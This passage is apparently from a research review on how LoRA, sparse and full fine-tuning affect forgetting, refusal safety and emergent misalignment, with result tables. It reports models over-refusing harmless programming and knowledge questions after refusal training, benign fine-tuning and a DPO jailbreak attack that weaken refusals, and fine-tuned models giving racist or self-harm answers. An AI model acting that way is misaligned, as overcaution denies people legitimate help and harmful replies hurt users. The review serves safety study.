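Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97 across learning rates and checkpoints of RoBERTa, a small language model, and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. The number of intruder dimensions was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model.

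A high learning rate increases both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so their correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In one Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. That comparison is somewhat lenient, because weakening part of the original model should hurt its old abilities anyway. Shrinking the whole LoRA update would be a better control.

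The effect of rank also depends on the LoRA scale α. When α was twice the rank, high-rank adapters had fewer intruder dimensions. When α was fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions and forgot more, despite similar accuracy on the new task.

Intruder dimensions can also accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. LoRA lost its earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. This conflicts with the BERT experiment described earlier, in which LoRA forgot much less over a sequence of tasks. The reason is unclear, but the conflict makes it hard to rely on low rank as protection through repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

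### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

LoRA restricts the rank of a change but can alter nearly every weight. Reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning often makes a high-rank change to a small share of the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training, covering seven algorithms and ten models. Reinforcement learning had changed only 4% to 32% of the weights, although nothing in the training encouraged sparsity, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. Their definition of reinforcement learning includes methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) that learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

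The changed weights were spread across almost all layers, and the updates had nearly full rank. Sparsity and low rank are thus separate properties. If training changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it changes only about 0.02% of the entries, but the update has the maximum rank of 4,096.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tracked the weights during a training run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. About 20% of the weights changed consistently. Another 8% changed during training but returned to their starting values, and the remaining 72% never visibly changed.

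The KL penalty was not responsible for the sparsity, since 69.8% of a Qwen model's weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it. The source of the training data mattered much more. Supervised training on correct answers a model had written itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7%. Training on familiar data therefore seems to produce sparse updates and, as earlier experiments found, less forgetting, but this doesn't show that the sparsity prevents the forgetting.

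### Tolerance, number formats and optimizers

The size of the effect depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Their appendix also gives results for a much stricter tolerance.

| Model and algorithm | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
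| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |

The most striking figures are among the least robust to the choice of tolerance. Eurus 7B, which had the sparsest update under the looser tolerance, has seven times as many changed weights under the stricter one. Even under the stricter tolerance, most weights in all six models remain unchanged.

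Rounding also hides small changes. These models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, the available values are about 0.00006 apart. Training software usually adds up small updates in a more precise copy, but the saved weight doesn't change until the total reaches about half that gap. The available values are closer together for smaller weights, so a weight below about 0.002 can move to a new stored value and still fall within a tolerance of 0.00001.

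Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided the second problem by counting a weight as changed only if its stored bfloat16 value differed. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in the models they examined, and supervised fine-tuning changed at least 81%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity under reinforcement learning. They also note that most of the sparsity in *RL's Razor* disappeared when the weights were stored in a more precise format. The 72% of weights that showed no change under PRIME may therefore have received updates too small to alter their stored values.

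Rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 44% expected by chance. They then changed the weights in some attention layers of another model while keeping the outputs exactly the same. After training, the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance. The location of a change therefore depends partly on how the weights encode the model's behavior, not only on the behavior itself.

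The optimizer has an even larger effect on the count. Unlike plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which can push them past the rounding threshold. In *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while SGD changed only 0.01%. The two trained models averaged 55.6% and 55.8% on six mathematics and science tests. Both counts use the fixed tolerance, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but two models can evidently learn equally well even when their counts differ several hundredfold. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed.

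The change is still sparse in that most of the saved weights are the same as before. But this sparsity depends on the learning rate, the number format and the optimizer, and a developer might change any of these for unrelated reasons. The weights that do change could also affect refusals.

### Training only the subnetwork

A mask enforces sparsity by freezing some weights during training. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) first ran full training with DPO and PRIME, noted which weights had changed, and then repeated the training with all other weights frozen. The masked models scored slightly higher on average than the fully trained ones, with 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. The masked and fully trained models matched in 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and in all of them when the tolerance was raised to 0.0001.

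The similar scores are good evidence that the subnetwork is enough to learn the task, but the matching weights are weaker evidence that masked training recovers the same model. The frozen weights match by construction, because the mask freezes exactly the weights that full training left unchanged. If the share of weights that changed was similar to that in the released DPO and PRIME models, only about two-thirds of the trainable weights matched for DPO and three-fifths for PRIME. The matches at the looser tolerance are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the original model's weights would pass the same test.

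If masked training does produce the same weights as full training, the two models respond identically to every prompt, including harmful requests. If full training weakened refusals, masked training weakened them just as much. The mask would add no restraint, because it freezes only weights that full training would have left unchanged. Such a mask could save computation, but it didn't in this experiment, because finding it required a complete run of full training. Masks do partly carry over between runs. With a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

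A mask can restrain a model only if training with it produces a different model than full training would. Zhu and colleagues tested several masks chosen before training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no KL penalty. They ranked the weights by their size in a low-rank approximation of each matrix and called the highest-ranking ones principal weights. One mask left about 70% of the weights trainable, favoring small and non-principal ones. The KL divergence from the reference model rose almost as it did in full training, and final accuracy was comparable. A second mask allowed only the top half of principal weights to change. Divergence rose more slowly, but accuracy was the worst of the masks they tried, so this mask restrained the outputs partly by preventing learning.

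Much smaller masks can also support learning. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, chose weights by their sensitivity, as given by the diagonal entries Fᵢ of the Fisher matrix. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ.

In reinforcement learning, s is the typical deviation of the reward from its average on the same prompt. It can't exceed 0.5 if every reward is 0 or 1. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.0001 would then have an expected gradient of at most 0.005, so the gradient alone would tend to move it little. The bound applies to one step at a time and doesn't account for the optimizer, which can enlarge small gradients.

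In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of those with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the weights with the highest initial values. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training on mathematics, and training 5% gave 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did much worse.

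Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' theory that reinforcement learning avoids the most sensitive weights. Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity directly, whereas Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in. Zhu and colleagues also counted visible changes, which favors small weights because they need smaller updates to register.

A mask that selects weights with high Fisher values is not a cautious choice for safety, because it trains the weights where a small change most affects the outputs. But Fisher values depend on the prompts, which here were mathematics problems. A weight that matters only for refusals could have a low value on those prompts, so the mask would freeze it. Freezing it might protect refusals if the optimizer would otherwise have enlarged the weight's small updates.

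A model trained through a 0.1% mask could refuse more or fewer harmful requests than a fully trained one. The argument about identical models doesn't rule this out, because equal scores on mathematics do not imply equal weights. Zhang and colleagues leave the preservation of earlier abilities to future work.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Another approach chooses the trainable weights partly by what the model should retain. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of one million memory slots replaces part of one layer. Each lookup reads only 32 slots. For every training batch, the method ranks the slots and updates only the highest-ranking ones, 500 in the main experiment. The score for slot i is

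(share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log( (N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1) ),

where N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the reads. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that appears in 9 of them scores 0.046. One that appears in all of them scores zero, because changing it could disturb much of what the model already does.

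The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of factual knowledge, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method used SGD and the others used AdamW, which may have widened the gap. But Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, and that switching to SGD did not help the other two in the same way.

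Much of the protection against forgetting came from knowing which slots the model used for other purposes, not from sparsity alone. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting, even though those slots were only part of the table. Choosing the same number of slots by how often the batch read them, without considering the background text, also caused more forgetting. To protect refusals in the same way, the background sample would presumably need to include harmful requests and the model's refusals of them.

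Adding memory slots to an existing model has given more modest results. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Its score rose by 2.5 points, while two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned more but forgot more, so the sparse method's advantage may come partly from learning less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting, and finds that a different rule for choosing slots reduces it further when the new data gives only a weak training signal.

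None of these masking or memory experiments measures refusals. The closest is *LoRI* (2025), which applies fixed masks to LoRA adapters. It trains an adapter on safety data, then trains the same adapter on other tasks, using a different mask for each. The masks overlap very little, and *LoRI* reports less forgetting of the safety training. This is encouraging, but the method itself trained that safety behavior into a sparse adapter, so the result doesn't show that a mask would protect an ordinary chat model's refusals during later fine-tuning.

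Keeping the safety weights fixed isn't enough either, because other weights affect the same outputs. Suppose a model refuses when 2a + wb is positive, where a and b are two features of the prompt, and both equal 1 for a harmful request. The safety weight is 2, and the task weight w starts at 0. If training on the task moves w to −3, the total falls from 2 to −1 and the model complies, even though the safety weight is still 2.

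## Safety benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning

Freezing the weights behind a refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse, so researchers have to test this directly by fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data and then sending it harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that full fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. According to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 study also reported that some methods that train few weights may do even more damage.

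Several later studies found the same weakening. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two proposed explanations. Safety training may be brittle, so that almost any further training disturbs it, or the original pretrained model may resist safety training. Neither gives an obvious reason why a small adapter would be harmless.

### Four methods on four chat models

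Taraghi and colleagues tested whether methods that train few weights avoid the problem. They picked methods that developers use, based on the configuration files of 49,982 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. LoRA was used for 48,007 of these models, and the other three methods are much rarer. IA3 multiplies some of the signals inside each layer by trainable numbers, which strengthens or weakens them. Prompt tuning places a few trainable vectors in front of the user's text, as if they were extra words. P-tuning does the same but trains a small additional network to produce the vectors.

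They applied each method to chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. The training data came from UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT, or UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had rated. Each run trained on about 20,800 examples for one or five passes. Three runs per setting produced 264 models.

The safety test was HEx-PHI, which has 30 harmful requests in each of eleven categories. The categories are general illegal activity, fraud, malware, invasion of privacy, hate and violence, child abuse, adult content, physical harm, economic harm, political campaigning and personalized financial advice. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was safe. The share of safe responses is close to a refusal rate, but it also counts harmless answers that don't refuse. Before fine-tuning, this share was 93.9% for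 Llama, 92.1% for Gemma, 83.9% for Qwen and 55.2% for Mistral.

Across all the fine-tuned models, the score fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but results varied widely by method. LoRA and IA3 each improved safety in six of the eleven categories, while prompt tuning worsened it in seven and P-tuning in all eleven. The paper describes the gains from both LoRA and IA3 as significant, but its overall test for LoRA narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.059).

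The effect on safety also depended on the base model. Gemma became less safe in every category, while Qwen improved slightly. Mistral varied the most. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, and P-tuning caused its largest drops in safety. Llama looked stable under every method, partly because Taraghi and colleagues excluded models that produced invalid outputs or could no longer hold a conversation, which left at most 3 of the 18 prompt-tuned Llama models.

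These results are strong evidence that training few parameters does not by itself preserve safety. A prompt of 20 vectors for Llama has only 81,920 trainable parameters, about 0.001% of the model's size. Prompt tuning also leaves every original weight unchanged, so the weight change has zero size, zero rank and no nonzero entries. The outputs can still change, because every layer processes the extra vectors along with the user's request.

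Taraghi and colleagues also varied the size of three of the methods, using five passes through UltraFeedback. The table shows the average change in safety, in percentage points, across the four base models.

| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

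The main experiment used 20 vectors for P-tuning, so P-tuning's poor result in all eleven categories may apply only to short prompts. With 50 vectors, its average change went from negative to positive and exceeded IA3's gain of 1.0 point in the same comparison. The paper nevertheless concludes that these settings don't reverse the overall pattern. LoRA's safety rose with its rank, although one would expect the opposite if a tight limit protected refusals. The differences between ranks were not statistically significant, but a comparison of only four base models could easily miss a real effect.

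LoRA's gains more likely came from the training data than from preserving the original model, since preservation alone would have left the score unchanged. The highly rated answers in UltraFeedback may include refusals of harmful requests, and Mistral, which started at 55.2%, had the most room to learn from them.

Averages can hide losses in some categories. Child abuse content and adult content were among the safest categories before training and had some of the steepest drops. A ceiling effect probably explains part of this, because a category that starts at 100% can only fall, and a single unsafe response lowers it by 3.3 points. The ranking of the methods does not seem to depend on the judge, since it was the same when GPT-4.1 graded 19,800 of the responses.

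Taraghi and colleagues also trained 96 models on programming instructions. Overall safety fell significantly, about as much as in matching runs on conversations. None of their experiments included full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether LoRA is safer than training every weight.

### Conflicting results for LoRA

Other studies found that ordinary LoRA weakens safety. *SaLoRA* (2025) trained several chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a set of general instructions without harmful content. LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA all made every model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on GSM8K's mathematics problems substantially reduced their safety. Both papers propose an alternative to ordinary LoRA, so the researchers had some incentive to choose settings in which it does badly. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*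 (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that training with ordinary LoRA on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%.

The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. *SaLoRA* used 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the lower of the two rates that Taraghi and colleagues tried. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they tested models with strong safety training at low rates. In that paper's experiments on specific tasks, Mistral lost substantial safety even at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent difference between that rate and a rate fifty times higher, but they excluded models that broke down, which happened more often at high rates.

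The fine-tuning data probably matter as well, since conversations with a well-behaved assistant can include refusals and arithmetic problems do not. This difference could explain why Mistral gained under LoRA in one study and lost in the other, though no experiment here isolates the cause.

### Using an adapter to add refusals

LoRA can also add refusals while protecting a model's other abilities. Developers often need this for reasoning models. Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, and restoring them can damage its reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether LoRA avoids it.

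They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They applied rank-1 LoRA only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. After every pass through the data, they measured safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. The best LoRA checkpoints of the smaller model scored higher than the original on every reasoning test, with a safety score about 0.03 below full fine-tuning on a scale from 0 to 1. In the larger model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and lost a little reasoning accuracy. These comparisons somewhat overstate LoRA's performance, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same tests, and one of those tests, the AIME mathematics competition,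 has only 30 problems.

Very small adapters did best. Reasoning declined slightly from rank 1 to rank 8 and more noticeably at rank 64, where safety was also worse. Adapting only the up projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP layer, worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming tests. Training only the middle layers, 17 to 32, balanced safety and reasoning better than training only early or late layers, and nearly as well as training all of them.

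Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why a low rank helps. In their linear model, the old and new tasks use perpendicular directions of the input, and the old directions act as noise in the new task. An adapter of rank r can spend q of its directions on learning the new task and the other r − q on erasing the old one. If both kinds of error count equally, the best q minimizes

Σ_{i>q} aᵢ² + Σ_{i>r−q} bᵢ²,

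where the aᵢ are the strengths of the new task's directions and the bᵢ are those of the old task's, each sorted from strongest to weakest.

Suppose the new task needs one direction of strength 3, and the old task uses ten of strength 1. A rank-1 adapter learns the new task and leaves the old one intact, because learning the new direction reduces the error by 9, while erasing an old one would reduce it by 1. A rank-4 adapter also erases three of the ten old directions, and full fine-tuning erases all ten.

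The same theory suggests why LoRA may fail to protect refusals in ordinary fine-tuning. If one of the old directions had a strength of 4, a rank-2 adapter would learn the new task and erase that direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier evidence that a single direction inside a model can control whether it refuses, so one direction is presumably enough to remove refusals as well as to add them.

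The experiment doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from LoRA's low rank. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned models may have lost reasoning ability because their steps were too large. The benefit also disappeared when the comparison was repeated on a model without reasoning training.

Some of the loss in reasoning may come from refusals of harmless questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming problems, and that starting its answer with a short introduction to the code effectively forced it to write the program. They left out this introduction because it gave that model an unfair advantage. If the introduction can restore the ability, full fine-tuning had suppressed it rather than erased it.

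Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a similar benefit in ordinary chat models. They trained the models on safe responses to 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). One version of full fine-tuning also included 12,000 general examples. The jailbreak columns show how often a separate set of jailbreaks succeeded, and the other columns show accuracy.

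| Training | Qwen 7B, jailbreaks | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Llama 8B, jailbreaks | Llama 8B, mathematics | Llama 8B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 71.2% | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 60.4% | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| Full, refusals and general data | 16.25% | 61.4% | 15.30% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80% | 70.2% | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

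The Llama results are stronger evidence for LoRA than the Qwen results, because both methods made Llama almost equally safe when the training data contained only refusals. In Qwen, full fine-tuning reduced jailbreaks much more than LoRA did, so an earlier checkpoint from full fine-tuning might have kept more of the model's mathematical ability. This comparison is fairer than Xue and Mirzasoleiman's because LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, although the full fine-tuning rate was very low at 10⁻⁶.

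Excessive refusal again explains part of the difference. Llama's knowledge score of 9.3% is far below the 25% that guessing would give on a four-choice test, and Mou and colleagues found that models trained only on refusals often rejected harmless requests. LoRA's advantage may therefore come partly from learning to refuse a narrower range of requests.

LoRA also improved safety less than full fine-tuning did when training with DPO. Jailbreaks still succeeded against Qwen 29.4% of the time with LoRA and 15.95% with full fine-tuning. This resembles the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

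In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did. Yet after training on refusals, it shifted the model's internal signals less than full fine-tuning on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. The strongest input directions of the LoRA updates had a similarity below 0.1 to those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's low similarity is unsurprising because its input matrix starts out random, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. But adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original weights, so the random start can't be the whole explanation.

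### The claim that guardrails require adapters

Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, make the strongest claim for adapters. They conclude that parameter-efficient fine-tuning is "mandatory to maintain compliance guardrails" for companies in regulated industries that use small models with safety training. Their main evidence is that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SVAMP, a test of arithmetic word problems, collapsed after they trained it on mathematics. They did not test refusals or harmful requests.

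The collapse is also very small. The model scored 2.33% before training, 0.00% after full fine-tuning, 1.00% after LoRA and 1.33% after DoRA. These figures match a test of 300 problems, on which the scores would be seven, zero, three and four correct answers. If full fine-tuning and LoRA were equally good, a gap of three or more problems would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The model's starting SVAMP score of 2.33% may reflect the format of its answers more than its arithmetic, since the same model solved 35.6% of the GSM8K problems, which generally take more steps. Full fine-tuning raised its GSM8K score to 38.6%, close to the 39.3% that LoRA reached.

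Nair and Tao interpret the SVAMP result as the loss of "safety and robustness vectors", which they say adapters preserve by leaving the original weights frozen. They did not look for such vectors in the weights, and prompt tuning shows that frozen weights don't guarantee the same behavior. They also argue that LoRA strictly bounds the distance from the original model by (α/r) times the sizes of A and B. But training can make A and B larger, so the formula sets no fixed limit. They attribute intruder dimensions to full fine-tuning, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found these mainly in LoRA models.

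The paper gives some reason to prefer adapters for very small models. A 360-million-parameter model's scores fell on all four mathematics tests after full fine-tuning and rose on all four after LoRA. But these results concern mathematical ability, and Gemma-2B did better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA on every test.

### Comparing refusals directly

A fair test of the claim would measure refusals after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with a learning rate chosen separately for each. The closest direct comparisons give conflicting results. Springer and colleagues trained models on 100 mathematics problems, using the same learning rate for both methods. LoRA left Llama less harmful than full fine-tuning did, but left Qwen slightly more harmful. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an attack that fine-tunes on harmless data, Llama-3.1-8B complied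 with 84.6% of harmful requests after LoRA and 63.3% after full fine-tuning.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning in models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and chose a separate learning rate for each method. At the original rates, full fine-tuning led by about 2 points, and an equivalence test was inconclusive. With rates chosen on separate validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, averaged over 15 runs each, and the methods were equivalent to within 1 point. The new rate also cut the variation between LoRA runs by about two-thirds.

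This result shows that a small difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on a safety task can come entirely from the learning rate. It doesn't establish which method better preserves refusals, because a model can recognize a harmful prompt without refusing it. The larger differences in refusals may have other causes, but experiments that use the same learning rate for both methods can't rule out the learning rate as a cause.

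## Emergent misalignment experiments with adapters and full fine-tuning

Refusal tests use harmful requests, but a fine-tuned model can also give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that very narrow training can cause this. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack, without mentioning the flaw. The models then sometimes expressed racist or sexist views, or suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA.

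A rank-32 adapter therefore did not confine the change to code. This result does not show whether full fine-tuning on the same data would have done more damage or less.

### The same code, two training methods

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B with either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, in both cases for one pass through the same insecure code. They trained control models on secure answers to the same requests. Each model gave 100 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

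| Starting model | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 3.41% | 0.09% | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Base version | 1.84% | 0.44% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Each figure pools four training runs with different random seeds. In the chat model, LoRA produced ten times as much broad misalignment as full fine-tuning, though it should have produced less if adapters protected the original behavior. But the LoRA runs varied widely. Including an earlier fifth run, the chat model's rates were 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%, the last of which equals the rate for its secure-code control. The rate under full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75%.

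The learning rate explained several earlier contrasts but does not explain this one. Full fine-tuning used 2 × 10⁻⁵ and LoRA used 10⁻⁵. When Drake and Eberstadt reran LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with the same training software as full fine-tuning, 3.50% of the chat model's answers were still misaligned.

A tenfold difference probably overstates the effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the chat model answered most questions with code, even questions about its wishes or opinions, and the scoring counts misalignment only in prose. In one run, 702 of 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose. The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ may also have been too high, since reducing it lowered the final training loss. The table compares the chat model's results at three learning rates, using one seed.

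| Full fine-tuning rate | Training loss | Misaligned answers | Coherent prose answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.202 | 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.178 | 7 | 429 | 1.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.159 | 6 | 196 | 3.1% |

The comparable share for rank-32 LoRA with the same seed was 6.1%. By this measure, LoRA was between two and six times as misaligned as full fine-tuning, though the lower figure is based on six answers. Asking a fully fine-tuned code model to reason step by step gives a cleaner check, because it raised the share of prose to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned. Full fine-tuning seems to have spread less misalignment from this dataset than LoRA did, but the margin is uncertain.

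### Rank and the amount of training

Misalignment fell as adapter rank rose, the opposite of what would be expected if a small adapter protected the original model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. A shift from prose to code explains only part of the decline, since the misaligned share of prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

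Drake and Eberstadt predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, but this was not true at the lowest rate.

| Rank | Learning rate | Training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
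| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The rank-1 adapter at the lowest learning rate learned nothing and wrote no code. The remaining rows are ordered by falling training loss, and across them the misaligned share of prose rises to 19.6% and then falls to 1.7%. An adapter that has partly learned the task appears to be the most dangerous. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to rank and learning rate together, since both determine how far an adapter trains.

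Full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers, even though its loss of 0.202 was close to that of the rank-1 adapter that produced 10.4%. How far the training went therefore cannot explain this result, and something about the form of the update must matter as well.

The rank series has only one seed, which is a serious weakness because results in the main experiment ranged from 0.12% to 5.50% across seeds. The pattern also didn't appear in smaller models. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A low learning rate may be part of the reason, since another group trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA at ten times the learning rate and found 4.0% misalignment. In Gemma-2-27B, a model from another family, the training roughly doubled the amount of insecure code, but only 1.7% of answers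 were broadly misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control.

### Medical advice

Full fine-tuning lost its advantage when the training data contained bad medical advice, in which each answer to a health question recommends something plainly harmful. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the 32-billion-parameter chat model, with one seed per result.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
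|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

The training data affected misalignment far more than the fine-tuning method did. Replacing insecure code with medical advice increased misalignment fivefold under LoRA, and from almost none to 22% under full fine-tuning. Choosing full fine-tuning over LoRA because of the insecure-code result would have reduced misalignment very little with the medical data.

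More openly harmful data did not always cause more misalignment, so someone reading through the data would not have ranked the risks correctly. Drake and Eberstadt rated how explicit the harm was in four datasets and compared the ratings with misalignment after full fine-tuning. Dangerous advice about extreme sports had the highest rating, 66 out of 100, but led to only 6.4% misaligned answers. Risky financial advice, rated 53, led to 13.9%, and bad medical advice, rated 48, led to 21.7%.

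### The persona account

To explain why a tighter limit on the weights would spread more misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt build on Wang and colleagues (2025), who found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to a general misaligned persona and can increase or decrease misaligned behavior. If a model has such a persona before fine-tuning, it can learn to write insecure code either by developing a specialized coding habit or by expressing the persona more strongly, which also makes insecure code more likely. Expressing the persona fits the data less exactly but requires less learning.

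A hypothetical example shows how rank could determine which of the two a model learns. Suppose turning up the persona takes one direction in each weight matrix and removes 60% of the avoidable training loss, while the specialized habit takes ten directions, each of which removes 10%. A rank-1 adapter then reduces the loss most by turning up the persona, but a rank-10 adapter can remove all of the avoidable loss through the specialized habit alone. The rank-1 adapter is limited by its number of directions rather than its number of trainable weights, since it has about 8 million weights when applied to every matrix of this model.

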